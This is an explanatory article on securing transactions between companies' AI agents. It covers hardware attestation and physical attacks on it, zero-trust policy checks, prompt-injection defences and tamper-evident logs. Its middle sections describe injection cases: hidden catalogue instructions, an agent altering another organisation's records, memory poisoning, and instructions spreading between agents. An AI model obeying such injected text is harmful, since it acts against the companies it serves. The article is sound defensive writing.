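In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on trusted execution environments that requires physical access to the server. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment costs less than $1,000 and that the attack affects Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. The researchers extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated machines that still had trusted status. They also used such keys to pass NVIDIA's attestation for work running without protection. Two attacks published a few weeks earlier, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on an older type of memory, and the device for Battering RAM cost about $50. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, stresses that cloud services, finance and defence contractors rely widely on the affected products.

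Anyone who has an attestation key can sign evidence for software that never ran. An attacker can use a key from their own machine, without entering D's building, unless A checks whose machine produced the evidence.

Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to resist such attacks. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) explains that TDX and SEV-SNP encrypt memory against passive physical attacks, but their makers explicitly exclude active tampering with the hardware. Sardar and colleagues found no entry for TEE.fail or WireTap in the public register of flaws. The other hardware flaws in their comparison had severities of 2.5 to 5.9, below the 7.5 for the relay flaw, and they conclude that attested connections are currently among the weakest links. But severity scores partly reflect how hard it is to reach the target, so the comparison is not very reassuring if the attacker is a technician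 at D.

A can reduce the risk by accepting evidence only from machines held by known organisations. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that an owner act as the endorser for its own machines. *TEE Anchor* (2026) extends this idea to chips from different makers and argues that proof of ownership also helps against relays. *Proof of Cloud* ties the evidence to a particular data centre and reports tests on Google Cloud servers with Intel TDX. Both approaches bring back some of the trust in the operator that the hardware was supposed to make unnecessary, since A relies on D to keep attackers away from the servers and to employ honest technicians.

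### Secret instructions and published software

B's instructions to its agent may include the lowest price it can accept, and its model may have cost millions to train, so B won't show either to A. A hash lets A check that they haven't changed without reading them. But a simple hash can give away a detail that is easy to guess. If a competitor knows all of B's instructions except the maximum discount, a whole number from 0 to 30%, it can hash all 31 versions and see which one matches. To prevent this, B can add a long random number that it keeps secret:

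reference value = H(random number ‖ instructions)

A can tell from the hash that the instructions are the ones B approved, but not whether they are acceptable. V could read them under a confidentiality agreement and sign a statement that the instructions with this hash forbid the agent to pass on customers' drawings. A similar approach works for the model. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes verifiable "property cards", which prove how a model scored on tests of performance, fairness or safety. If the test runs in a trusted execution environment, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) can stay secret. A still has to trust V's reading of the instructions and the judgement of whoever chose the test.

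Apple discloses much more about Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for an iPhone's own processor. When it announced the service in June 2024, Apple promised to publish the software of every version it puts into use. It records each version's hash in a public log, and an iPhone sends its data only to servers whose attested measurements appear there. Researchers can download a version, compare its hash with the log and run the software on a Mac in a test environment that Apple provides. Users must still trust Apple's chips, and the system helps only if someone examines the published software.

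B could combine the two approaches by publishing the program around its model and using hashes for the instructions and weights.

### Different chips, or no special chips

A's agent may run on an Intel processor and B's on an AMD one, and each maker has its own format for evidence. If V understands both, it can issue results in one format, so A and B don't need to know the details of either chip. CrossGuard, a design that Otsuka and colleagues describe, lets machines protected by Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP verify each other. It ties each agent's identity to its protected environment through records on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Otsuka and colleagues warn that the journal that published CrossGuard shares its name with a former Elsevier journal but has no connection to it, so companies should look for independent tests before relying on the design.

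*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes BAID, a system that uses zero-knowledge proofs instead of trusted hardware. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. BAID builds an agent's identifier from hashes of its program and configuration, and the agent proves that the registered program, with the registered configuration, produced a given result. B could check this about A's agent without seeing its code or instructions.

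Producing the proof takes much longer than checking it. On a computer with an Apple M1 chip, it took 15 seconds to prove that the registered user was operating the agent, 31 seconds to prove the configuration and 38 to 40 seconds to prove each turn of a conversation. A three-turn conversation therefore took about 2 minutes and 43 seconds to prove, while each check took at most 93 milliseconds. If A's agent produced all these proofs for each of 300 daily orders, the computer would need about 13.5 hours. BAID may suit a few valuable contracts, but it is too slow for routine purchasing on such a machine.

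The proof also does not cover the model. BAID's agent sends its questions to a model on an outside server, and the proof shows only that the answer came from that server.

### Which model answered

This matters whenever B rents its model from a supplier. The supplier could save money by sending some questions to a smaller model, and B might never notice. B has several ways to check:

| Method | What it establishes | Main weakness |
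|---|---|---|
| Proof of the connection, as in BAID | The answer came from the supplier's server | The supplier can run any model there |
| Attestation of the supplier's server | The server loaded model files with the approved hash | The supplier has to offer it, and physical attacks remain possible |
| SVIP | A particular model produced the answer | It was designed for open-source models |
| Zero-knowledge proof of the model's whole calculation | The answer follows from a particular model and input | *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* describes the computing cost as prohibitive |
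| Regular test questions | The answers resemble earlier ones | The same model can give different answers, and a substitute may answer just as well |

SVIP identifies a model using a signal derived from its hidden states, the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. According to Otsuka and colleagues, this can link a specific answer to a specific model, which a log kept outside the model can't do. SVIP doesn't reveal whether a prompt injection influenced the answer.

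### A model update that every partner rejects

Suppose B installs a better, thoroughly tested model for its sales agent overnight. The model files have a new hash, so the agent's evidence no longer matches the reference value that B's 40 customers hold. By the time their offices open, none of their agents will send B a drawing. Some customers may then switch the check off to get their orders through and forget to switch it back on.

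B can avoid this by announcing the new value early. Birkholz and colleagues allow a verifier to accept any value in a set, so customers can accept both versions during the changeover:

| Date | B's agent runs | Customers accept |
|---|---|---|
| Before 7 June | Version 7 | Version 7 |
| 7 June: B announces version 8 | Version 7 | Versions 7 and 8 |
| 14 June: B installs version 8 | Version 8 | Versions 7 and 8 |
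| 16 June: the changeover ends | Version 8 | Version 8 |

The two extra days let B go back to version 7 if the new model causes problems. If version 7 has a serious security flaw, customers should stop accepting it as soon as version 8 is running, because an attacker could otherwise reinstall version 7 and still pass the check.

To save forty administrators from entering each new value by hand, B can sign a list of approved values for the customers' software to fetch, or all the customers can rely on V, which then updates a single list. In Nguyen and Husain's system, the new values arrive in the agent's identity token. In BAID, the owner updates the agent's entry on the blockchain, for about a quarter of the fee for registering a new agent. Automatic updates make B's signing key more valuable to a thief, who could use it to approve a malicious version for every customer at once. For an agent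 that handles drawings, A could require V's signature as well as B's.

Measuring each component separately also reduces the number of reference values needed. If B's machines may run any of three firmware versions, four operating system versions and five agent versions, a single hash of everything would need 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 reference values. Separate hashes need only 3 + 4 + 5 = 12, and a customer can see which part has changed. Information that changes every day, such as B's price list, should stay out of the measured instructions, because each change would make the check fail. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* includes a document that adds detail on reference values, which the working group left outside its scope when it wrote RFC 9334.

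A mismatch also doesn't have to stop all business. A could still ask an agent with an unknown version for catalogue prices while holding back drawings and large orders. This is especially useful if B rents its model, because the supplier may update it without telling B. B's contract with the supplier should therefore require advance notice of updates, or B may learn of one only when its customers' checks fail.

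## Checking every request where it arrives

When an order from A reaches B, it comes with a certificate, a token and sometimes evidence of what A's agent is running. B's software has to turn all this into a decision to allow or refuse the order, and then start afresh with the next one. Rose and colleagues set out seven principles for such a system in NIST's guide to zero trust. For B, they mean the following:

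| Principle | At B |
|---|---|
| Treat every data source and service as something to protect | The price list, the customer records, the order system and the sales agent each need protection |
| Secure all traffic, wherever it comes from | B also authenticates and encrypts its own sales agent's calls to its own order system |
| Grant access for one session at a time, with the fewest permissions that will do | Permission to ask for quotes doesn't let A's agent read invoices |
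| Let the decision depend on current circumstances | An order that passes at noon may wait for a person at three in the morning |
| Monitor the condition of all devices | A server at B that lacks security updates can't reach the customer records |
| Check identity and authority before access, and keep checking | If A withdraws the task halfway through, B ends the session |
| Collect information about requests and learn from it | B's staff look through refused requests and correct the rules |

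Rose and colleagues call these principles an ideal that an organisation may not fully reach. The principles apply to work with partners but not to the anonymous public, because B can't impose its internal policies on strangers. For unknown agents, *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends short-lived credentials that B can verify, along with cautious limits such as read-only access. For example, B could let a stranger's agent read its catalogue but not place orders.

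### One order, step by step

Three components control access to a protected system. The policy engine decides whether to allow a request and records the decision. The policy administrator carries out the decision by setting up or ending the session. The enforcement point sits in front of the system and blocks every request until the administrator has set up the session.

B needs a gateway in front of the sales agent and further enforcement points directly in front of the order system, the price list and the customer records. B doesn't have to write all of this software itself. Trent (2026), in *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not*, describes agentgateway, an Agentic AI Foundation project that routes messages between agents and applies policy to them.

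B runs the engine and the administrator on a separate network that no agent can reach. It also keeps them, and the enforcement points for its data, off D's computers. Otherwise a thief at D who took over the sales agent could switch off the checks on it.

Suppose A's purchasing agent orders 400 bearings for €18,000:

1. The agent sends the order to B's gateway with its certificate and token. The gateway holds the order and passes the details through the administrator to the policy engine.
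2. The engine checks the agent's identity and authority, looks up A's recent requests and any security warnings about A, and applies B's rules.
3. If the engine allows the order, the administrator opens a session between A's agent and B's sales agent, with a credential that works only for that session.
4. The sales agent reads the order and calls the order system to save it. Another enforcement point holds this call while the engine checks that the customer, the amount and the address match what A authorised.
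5. The order system saves the order, and the administrator ends the session.

Step 4 is needed even though B has already approved the order, because the gateway checks only A's request, and the sales agent may do something else in response. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore wants checks at every hop and again at the final tool or database. C needs its own enforcement point for the same reason.

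An agent's authority can also change during a task. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe a buyer who authorises an agent to spend $20,000, notices during several days of negotiation that the limit should have been $10,000, and corrects it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal for more than the buyer now allows. Red Hat's *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026) recommends checking on every call whether a token is still valid.

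The engine can require a request to meet every condition, or it can give each piece of evidence a weight and add up a score. With a score, strong evidence in one area can make up for weakness in another, so a perfect certificate might offset missing authority. It makes sense for B to require every condition for orders and to use scores only to choose which unusual requests a person should look at.

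The engine can also evaluate each request alone or take earlier ones into account. Rose and colleagues describe a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day and suddenly opens more than 100. Each request is within the officer's role, so the engine can detect the change only if it tracks earlier requests.

### Why the checks run outside the model

The sales agent would usually follow rules that B writes into its instructions, such as "never change one customer's order at the request of another", and adding them takes almost no work. But the model receives B's instructions and customer E's message as one stream of text, so it may follow E's message instead.

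*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the NCSC, Britain's cyber security agency, calls language models "inherently confusable" and warns that no product can fully remove the risk of prompt injection. It advises designers to focus on safeguards that limit what the system can do and don't use a language model. Ordinary code applies the same rule to a call no matter how persuasive the message that led to it.

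In a simulation by Nguyen and Husain, an agent at one organisation asked an agent at another to mark a student as graduated in the second organisation's records. With no rule in place, the second agent saved the change and confirmed it. When the researchers switched on a rule against writing at another organisation's request, the agent tried to make the same change, but the code blocked it. These were single runs, but across the whole experiment some models carried out attacks that others refused, so without rules in code, an organisation's protection could change whenever it changed models.

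### Five rules for B's systems

| Rule | Abuse it stops | Legitimate request it would wrongly block |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A partner may read its own records and add new orders, but not change existing records | E redirects A's order to E's warehouse | A corrects a typing error in its own order |
| 2. B accepts each transaction number once | Someone resends A's order to trigger a second delivery | A's agent resends an order because B's confirmation got lost |
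| 3. An order waits for a person if it takes the customer's total for the day above €20,000 | A hijacked agent places one huge order or many small ones | A's buyer has already approved an urgent order for €26,000 |
| 4. The sales agent may read at most 20 records at once, and 100 a day for any one customer | An intruder uses the agent to copy B's customer records | A's accountants need all of last year's invoices |
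| 5. Goods go only to addresses that the customer registered in advance | False text in an order diverts the delivery | A has just opened a new plant |

B set the €20,000 limit in rule 3 for all its customers and doesn't know that A's agent happens to have the same limit. Rules 1, 2 and 4 adapt stricter rules from Nguyen and Husain's simulation, in which partners could not write records at all and one sensitive office released only one record at a time. B can't ban all writing, because every order is a new record.

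If an order repeats an earlier transaction number and is otherwise identical, B can, instead of refusing it, return the original confirmation to show A's agent that the order went through. B should also refuse any order without a transaction number, because some models in the simulation left the number out and the rule then had nothing to compare.

The daily limit in rule 4 matters more than the limit per request. If B has 5,000 customer records, an intruder facing only the per-request limit could copy them all in 250 requests of 20, perhaps within minutes. A limit of 100 a day would stretch this to 50 days, giving B a good chance of noticing.

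For some patterns, a warning works better than a refusal. Nguyen and Husain let a single request read private data from two offices because ordinary tasks often need both, but they flagged such requests for later review in case someone was combining the data to profile a person.

### Harmful requests that pass every check

Suppose A's purchasing agent reads an online catalogue before it orders. Someone has hidden an instruction in it to choose a bearing that doesn't fit A's machines, and the agent orders 400 of them from B for €18,000. The certificate is genuine, the token covers the amount, attestation shows that the agent is running the approved model with the approved instructions, and the order breaks none of the five rules.

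The same can happen without an attacker. If A told its agent to make sure the plant never runs out of bearings, the agent might order three years' supply over a few weeks, with each order within its limit.

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) distinguishes three ways hostile text causes harm. The agent may mistake the text for an instruction from its user, as with the catalogue. It may copy data from the text into an action, such as a false address into an order. Or the text may sway a judgement the agent has to make. For example, a catalogue with invented test results could mislead even a model that never confused data with instructions, because the catalogue contains no instruction and A's agent has to read it to compare products.

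Hostile text can also reach B through A's agent. If the agent copies the text from a website into the comments on an order, B's sales agent receives it in a message with A's valid signature, which makes it look more trustworthy than it did on the website.

### Instructions that move from agent to agent

Such text is already common on at least one platform that agents read. Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment of Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, that found 506 injection attempts in 72 hours, including 60 duplicate posts from one source. The count doesn't measure how many agents obeyed. Another report found that the platform let anyone edit existing posts without logging in, so someone could turn a harmless post into a hostile one after it had been checked.

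Experiments show that instructions can spread beyond the first agent that reads them. In *CARI* (2026), an instruction passed through five coding agents in succession. The agents shared no conversation or memory, but each left a file for the next. The experiment does not establish how often this would happen. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) examines a similar spread between assistants that belong to different people, have private memories, and come into contact only through material that their users create and share. A, B and C are in a similar position, since their agents exchange only messages and files.

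An injected instruction can also stay in an agent's memory and take effect later. *MemHarmBench* (2026) tested agents that keep a memory between sessions. When an injected instruction had entered the memory and a later situation could trigger it, it redirected the agent's decision in 59 to 76% of cases, depending on the agent and model. If B's sales agent keeps notes on its customers, B's limits must therefore stay in force for as long as the agent keeps those notes.

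Testing each agent separately can miss these problems. According to the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), an attack on a group of agents can succeed even when every agent resists prompt injection on its own. For example, one agent may summarise a disputed claim as a fact, leaving the next agent no sign that anyone doubted it. The survey also describes a two-week live-laboratory study with eleven cases, which included identity spoofing (posing as someone else) and unsafe practices that spread from one agent to another.

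*ACIArena* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran 1,356 test cases on six widely used systems of cooperating agents, with one malicious agent at a time. Defences developed in simplified settings often failed in these systems, and some narrow defences created new weaknesses. The tests used old models such as GPT-4o, so the attack success rates are weak evidence about current agents. The results for the defences are still a good reason for B to test any product on its own agents before relying on it.

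### Limiting what hostile text can do

B can treat everything in a customer's message as data rather than instructions. The gateway accepts the part number, quantity, price and address in fixed fields, and ordinary code checks each one. Free text, such as a note about packaging, goes to a separate model that has no tools and can only return a summary. Reid and colleagues recommend a quarantined agent of this kind. A hidden instruction that takes over this model can, at worst, make it write a misleading summary.

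Just telling the sales agent to treat messages as data is a much weaker defence. The Record, a security news site, quotes the NCSC's warning that such methods impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two". *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites defences inside the model that seemed to stop nearly every attack but failed more than 90% of the time once attackers adapted. An adaptive attack on one defence outside the model succeeded in only 2.6% of attempts. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because they come from different researchers and the second is from a small preliminary test, but they support the NCSC's advice.

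Another defence is to track where data came from. B's software labels each piece of data with its source and a level of trust, and anything the agent produces gets the lowest level among its sources:

trust(result) = min(trust(source 1), trust(source 2), …)

If the sales agent takes a quantity from A's signed order and an address from an attached web page, the address keeps the web page's low trust level and the order system refuses it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes two systems built on this idea. CaMeL separates the steps of a task from the data and restricts how outside data can influence the agent's actions. Fides labels data by confidentiality and trustworthiness, and enforces those labels while the agent works.

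Tracking is harder with a language model than with an ordinary program, which mostly copies values. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) explains that a model rewrites, summarises and translates, so the original words may disappear while their influence remains. If the word "urgent" in an email leads an agent to use a different tool, the resulting action may contain nothing from the email.

Cautious labelling can mark too much as untrusted. B's sales agent reads customers' messages all day, so the formula would label everything it wrote after the first message as untrusted. B can avoid this by starting a fresh session for each customer. Labels that A attaches can also help B, but only if B trusts A to attach them correctly.

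B can also reduce the agent's powers as soon as it has read outside text. While handling a message from E, the agent could be limited to reading E's orders, preparing changes without saving them, and writing to E's registered contacts. These limits are easy to enforce, but *Data Flow Control* (2026) objects that broad restrictions on tools and data also block safe actions because they ignore where the data goes. For example, E's accountant might never receive a harmless copy of an invoice. More precise tracking can be slow, and the same paper notes that an earlier system, DataLawyer, more than doubled the time each database query took when it recorded where data came from.

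### Identity or intent

Some critics argue that the industry is working on the wrong problem. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) says that the web's new identity layer for agents shows who is making a request but not whether to grant it. Corbado, which sells login products, quotes a similar criticism: "The key was authorized. The action was never governed." *Agents can be useful or secure*, from Auth0, which also sells identity products, argues that an agent's access should change with the task and describes evaluating intent as the new security perimeter.

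The order for the wrong bearings supports this objection. Tech Policy Press' *AI Agents Are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* explains that Web Bot Auth, which agents use to identify themselves to websites, shows which company operates an agent, and that the payment protocol x402 shows which user authorised it. The order could pass both checks, because A does operate the agent and A's buyer did authorise it.

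But B receives only a message, so it can't read intent directly, and it isn't clear whose intent would count. A's buyer wants bearings that fit, A's agent intends to order ones that don't, and whoever wrote the hidden instruction may want something else. If B required the agent to state its purpose, a hijacked agent would state a plausible one. If B used another model to judge the purpose, that model would be reading text that an attacker may have written.

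B can still limit what a request does, whatever its purpose. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the agency's advice to reduce "the risk and the impact" instead of hoping for a complete fix. Under rule 3, a hijacked agent at one customer can order goods worth at most €20,000 a day before a person sees the order. Reid and colleagues also recommend a waiting period before transactions become final. If B shipped nothing until the next morning, A would have time to notice the mistake and cancel.

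The critics are right that identity is not enough, but these limits still depend on it, since B can't add up A's orders for the day without knowing which ones are A's.

Limiting effects doesn't catch everything either, because an order for the wrong bearings is within every limit B has set. A is better placed to stop that order because it knows which parts its machines take. Ordinary code at A could compare the part number with a list of those parts before the order leaves. For systems that can't tolerate the errors that remain, the NCSC says a language model may not be suitable.

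The standards do not yet settle these questions. Flanagan (2026) reports in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that the OAuth working group met several times in September to examine whether its long-standing assumptions still hold when agents act with less human involvement.

### What the checks cost

The rules add little delay, a fraction of a millisecond per request in Nguyen and Husain's simulation. Longer waits come from calls to other companies' servers and from human approval. Every request also depends on the policy engine, so Rose and colleagues warn that business operations suffer if the engine or an enforcement point is slow or unreachable. B should decide in advance how to handle this. For example, it could keep showing catalogue prices but hold all orders until the engine is back.

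False refusals are hard to avoid. Rose and colleagues expect an initial period of tuning, because badly configured rules will refuse requests that B should allow. B can spend two weeks recording what a new rule would have refused, then correct the rule before enforcing it. Even a well-tuned rule produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose B receives 2,000 requests a day, two of them harmful. A rule that stops both harmful requests and 1% of the others will stop about 22 requests a day, of which about 20 are legitimate.

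A person who reviews these 22 requests every day will soon expect each one to be harmless. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) names this approval fatigue as a primary risk for agents that need permission for every action, and proposes giving agents more freedom in stages. An agent at first only reads data, then prepares actions such as purchase orders for a person to approve. After at least four weeks, if people have accepted more than 95% of its recommendations and it has passed other checks, it may act alone within set limits and report afterwards.

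The acceptance rate is a weak test, however. In the framework's example, a healthcare IT team approved more than 95% of its agent's proposals without changes, which may mean that the proposals were good or that the reviewers had stopped reading them. B can find out by occasionally putting an order with an obvious mistake into the queue, such as 40,000 bearings for a customer that usually buys 400, and seeing whether anyone rejects it.

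## Keeping records that neither side can quietly change

Suppose the 400 bearings reach A's plant and don't fit. A says its agent ordered part 6205, and B says the agent ordered part 6206. Each company opens its log and finds an entry that supports its side. A log is often just a file, so an administrator at either company could have edited that company's log.

A tamper-evident log lets other people detect that an entry has been changed, though it doesn't stop anyone from changing it. The companies can then establish months later what B's systems received and did that morning.

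### What the records have to settle

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a traveller who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the traveller ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Without records that connect the request to the purchase, the traveller can't tell which of the three agents went wrong or whom to ask for a refund. An ordinary log may contain only "payment executed". Flanagan considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents.

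In the dispute over the bearings, A, B and C need to know who asked, on whose authority, which agent and model acted, what the agent did, and when. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose four types of record to cover this:

| Record | What it captures | Example from A's order |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Instructions, approvals, refusals and conversations between agents | A's buyer asks for 400 bearings, part 6205 |
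| Delegation | Who gives authority to whom, and within what limits | A's agent lets a sub-agent ask for quotes until 10:30 |
| Authorisation transition | Each change in what an agent may do | At 10:05, the buyer lowers the limit from €20,000 to €15,000 |
| Action | What happened at the system where the action took effect | At 10:07, B's order system saves order 7731 |

An auditor can work out what the agent was allowed to do at any moment by replaying the authorisation records in order. In this example, an €18,000 order at 10:07 exceeds the buyer's new limit. B could not have known that, because the token it received at 10:00 still permitted the purchase.

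B's action record for the order might contain these fields, most of which come from Kühlewind and Birkholz's examples:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Entry number and time | 48,213, at 10:07:31 |
| Trace number | A number that A, B and C all attach to their records of this purchase |
| Parent | The entry for the incoming order that led to this action |
| Acting agent | B's sales agent, running copy 212 |
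| On behalf of | A's purchasing agent, running copy 4821, for A's buyer no. 4417 |
| Model and instructions | Hashes from the latest attestation, or a note that there was none |
| Authority | Token 2: one order for up to €18,000, expires 10:15 |
| Action | Save order 7731: 400 bearings, part 6206, €18,000 |
| Decision | Allowed under version 31 of B's rules |
| Message hash | Hash of the signed order that arrived from A |

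The separate fields for the running copy, the model and the buyer follow the layers of identity that Otsuka and colleagues distinguish.

The order system should write this entry, because a hijacked sales agent could log a false account of its own actions. Kühlewind and Birkholz want the record to show the request as the receiving system observed it. It makes sense for B to log refused requests too. If an attempt to change A's delivery address succeeded, an investigator could learn a lot about it from a record of twenty refused attempts.

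### Linking each entry to the one before

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain. B's software hashes each new entry together with the previous hash:

h₁ = H(entry 1)

h₂ = H(entry 2 ‖ h₁)

h₃ = H(entry 3 ‖ h₂)

If someone changes the part number in entry 2, h₂ changes, and so does every hash after it. Anyone who kept a copy of h₃ can see that the log no longer produces the same value. Nguyen and Husain released software that keeps a signed log of this kind, which ties each allowed action to the agent's identity and model.

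A chain that only B holds gives little protection. An administrator who edits entry 2 can recompute all the later hashes in seconds, and the new chain will look valid. Removing the latest entries is even easier. If someone deletes the last two of five entries, h₁ to h₃ are still correct and nothing in the file shows that entries are missing. To detect this, someone outside B has to know how many entries there were and what the latest hash was.

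Checking a single entry also requires many others. To confirm that entry 500,000 belongs to a chain of a million entries, an auditor needs all 500,000 later entries in full to recompute the hashes up to the end. Most of them would concern B's other customers, and B has good reason not to show those to A.

### Finding one entry among a million

A Merkle tree solves this problem by combining hashes in pairs. With four entries, it looks like this:

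```
                    root = H(h12 ‖ h34)
                   /                   \
        h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2)         h34 = H(h3 ‖ h4)
          /          \             /          \
    h1 = H(e1)   h2 = H(e2)   h3 = H(e3)   h4 = H(e4)
```

Here e1 to e4 are the entries, and the root depends on all of them. If A already knows the root and wants to confirm that entry 3 is in the log, B sends it e3, h4 and h12. A's software then does three calculations:

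1. It hashes e3 to get h3.
2. It hashes h3 with h4 to get h34.
3. It hashes h12 with h34 and compares the result with the root.

If they match, entry 3 is in the log exactly as B sent it. A learns nothing about the other entries except two hashes. Microsoft's documentation for its transparency service requires the verifier to recompute the root this way, because some faulty programs would otherwise accept the service's value without checking it.

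The proof for four entries contains two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, show a proof from a log with eight entries, which has three. In general,

number of hashes = log₂(number of entries), rounded up

Twenty doublings give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries, so a log of about a million entries needs a proof of 20 hashes. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so the proof is 20 × 32 = 640 bytes long, shorter than many emails.

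B can also use the tree to prove that it has only added entries. If the log grows from four entries to eight, the new root is H(old root ‖ h5678), where h5678 covers the four new entries. B sends h5678 to A as a consistency proof. A hashes the old root it stored last week together with h5678 and checks that the result matches the new root. Logs of other sizes need a few more hashes, but the check works the same way.

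### Fixing the state of the log

A root is useful only if B can't later deny it. B therefore regularly signs a short summary of the log, the signed tree head:

tree head = Sign(B's private key, number of entries ‖ time ‖ root)

Once A holds B's signed tree head for 1,048,576 entries at noon, B can't present a log with 1,048,570 entries as complete at noon. Entries made after B's latest tree head can still disappear. If B signs a new tree head every minute and sends it to its customers, someone who wants to hide an entry has at most a minute to do it.

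B could still keep two logs, showing A one in which the order is for part 6206 and showing C, or a court, one in which that entry is different. Each log has its own properly signed tree heads, and both pass every check described so far. This is called equivocation. A and C could expose it by comparing tree heads, since two different roots for the same number of entries prove that B signed two versions. But A and C rarely talk to each other, and customers who don't know about each other can't compare tree heads.

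Witnesses make this comparison for them. A witness is an independent party, such as a trade association or an auditing firm, that receives each tree head from B with a consistency proof. It signs the tree head only if the log extends the last version it signed, which it can check without seeing any entries. A's software accepts a tree head only if enough witnesses have signed it.

The number of witness signatures A should require depends on how many dishonest witnesses it wants to be protected against. If there are n witnesses and A requires k signatures, two conflicting versions need k signatures each, so at least 2k − n witnesses must have signed both, which an honest witness never does. To show two versions, B needs one corrupt witness if A requires two signatures out of three, and two if A requires three out of four. Requiring all four would be stronger, but then one witness with a broken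 server would stop everyone from accepting new tree heads.

### Certificate Transparency

The best evidence that such logs work on a large scale comes from web certificates. Browsers accept certificates from any authority on their list, so one careless or hacked authority can issue a certificate for someone else's site. Before Certificate Transparency logs, the site's owner might never have found out.

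Under Certificate Transparency, certificate authorities submit the certificates they issue to public logs built on Merkle trees, and each log returns a signed promise to include the certificate. Major browsers reject certificates without these promises. Anyone can read the logs, so a company can use software to watch for certificates issued in its name. This is how Google discovered in 2015 that a subsidiary of the security company Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com that Google had never requested.

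Certificate Transparency detects a wrongly issued certificate only after the authority has issued it, and only if someone is checking the logs. An attacker may have a few hours or days to use the certificate. Certificate Transparency also exposes a log operator who removes or changes an entry, provided that people compare the tree heads they receive.

Much of the reason the logs have succeeded is that browsers refuse certificates that aren't in them. An authority that left a certificate out would be selling its customer something that doesn't work. A, B and C can create a similar incentive. If C's software won't send a lorry until B proves that the booking is in a log, B gains nothing by leaving it out.

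### From certificates to any signed statement

Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) generalises this idea. Its architecture document (Birkholz et al.) became an IETF standard in March 2026 and describes Certificate Transparency as one instance of the same design. A company signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature, checks the statement against its own published rules, adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt. The receipt contains the Merkle proof and the service's signature, so anyone who knows the service's public key can check the receipt offline.

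B could register a signed statement such as "order 7731 accepted, 400 bearings, part 6206" with a service that the trade association runs, and give A the receipt. To keep the details confidential, B can encrypt the statement or register only its hash. The companies can also register the same statement with several services, so that a company that distrusts one can rely on another.

Some of the standard's limits matter in a dispute. Statements may appear in the log in a different order from the one in which companies signed them, unless the service's rules require signing order. A service whose signing key has been stolen may restore its log to its state before the theft and continue from there. A should therefore keep its own copy of every statement and receipt so that it can register them again.

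SCITT was written mainly for software supply chains, where a statement might list a program's components, although it is described as applying to other goods too. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose using it to record the actions of AI agents. The web interface for SCITT services was still a draft in May 2026 (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs*).

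### Two companies, two logs

All of this makes it hard for B to change an entry once it has made one. It doesn't help if B never makes the entry. But A keeps a log too, and each log can expose gaps in the other if both companies sign receipts for the messages they get:

1. A's agent signs the order and sends it. A's log stores the order.
2. B's gateway stores the order and returns a receipt.
3. A's log stores the receipt.
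4. B's sales agent sends a signed confirmation, and A returns a receipt for it in the same way.

B's receipt has the form

receipt = Sign(B's gateway key, H(order) ‖ time received ‖ B's entry number)

The gateway signs it because its key, unlike the sales agent's, never reaches D's computers.

The argument about the part number is now easy to settle. A produces the order it says it sent, for part 6205, and an auditor hashes it. If the hash matches B's receipt, B received an order for part 6205 and something went wrong at B. If it doesn't match, but B holds an order for part 6206 with the valid signature of A's agent and the matching hash, A's agent ordered the wrong part. Other disagreements leave different traces:

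| A's log | B's log | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Order and B's receipt | No order | B received the order and deleted it or failed to log it |
| Order but no receipt | No order | The order may never have arrived, or B ignored it |
| No order | Order with A's signature | A deleted its entry, or someone else used the agent's key |
| Two orders, one receipt | Two orders | The second receipt got lost, or B never sent it |

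The entry number in B's receipt tells A where to look in B's log. If the receipt gives number 48,212 and the log has something else at that entry, B can't explain the mismatch by claiming it mislaid the order.

Receipts also prove which event came first without relying on anyone's clock. If B's clock is three minutes slow, B's receipt may carry an earlier time than A's order. But the receipt contains the order's hash, so B must have signed it after the order existed.

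The arrangement's weak point is a missing receipt. B could take A's signed order, send nothing back and wait to see whether the price of steel falls before deciding to accept. A would have no proof that B received the order. More receipts don't solve this, because whoever sends the last message never knows whether it arrived. A can limit the problem by writing an expiry time into each order and treating an order without a receipt as not placed. If A resends the order, it uses the same transaction number, so B's rule against duplicates prevents a second delivery.

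Kühlewind and Birkholz also suggest that each agent send its records straight to the other side's store, over the connection the two agents already have. Each company then holds a copy of the other's records that the other can't edit. This needs no outside service, but each company still runs its own store, so an outside auditor has to take more on trust than it would with an independent store.

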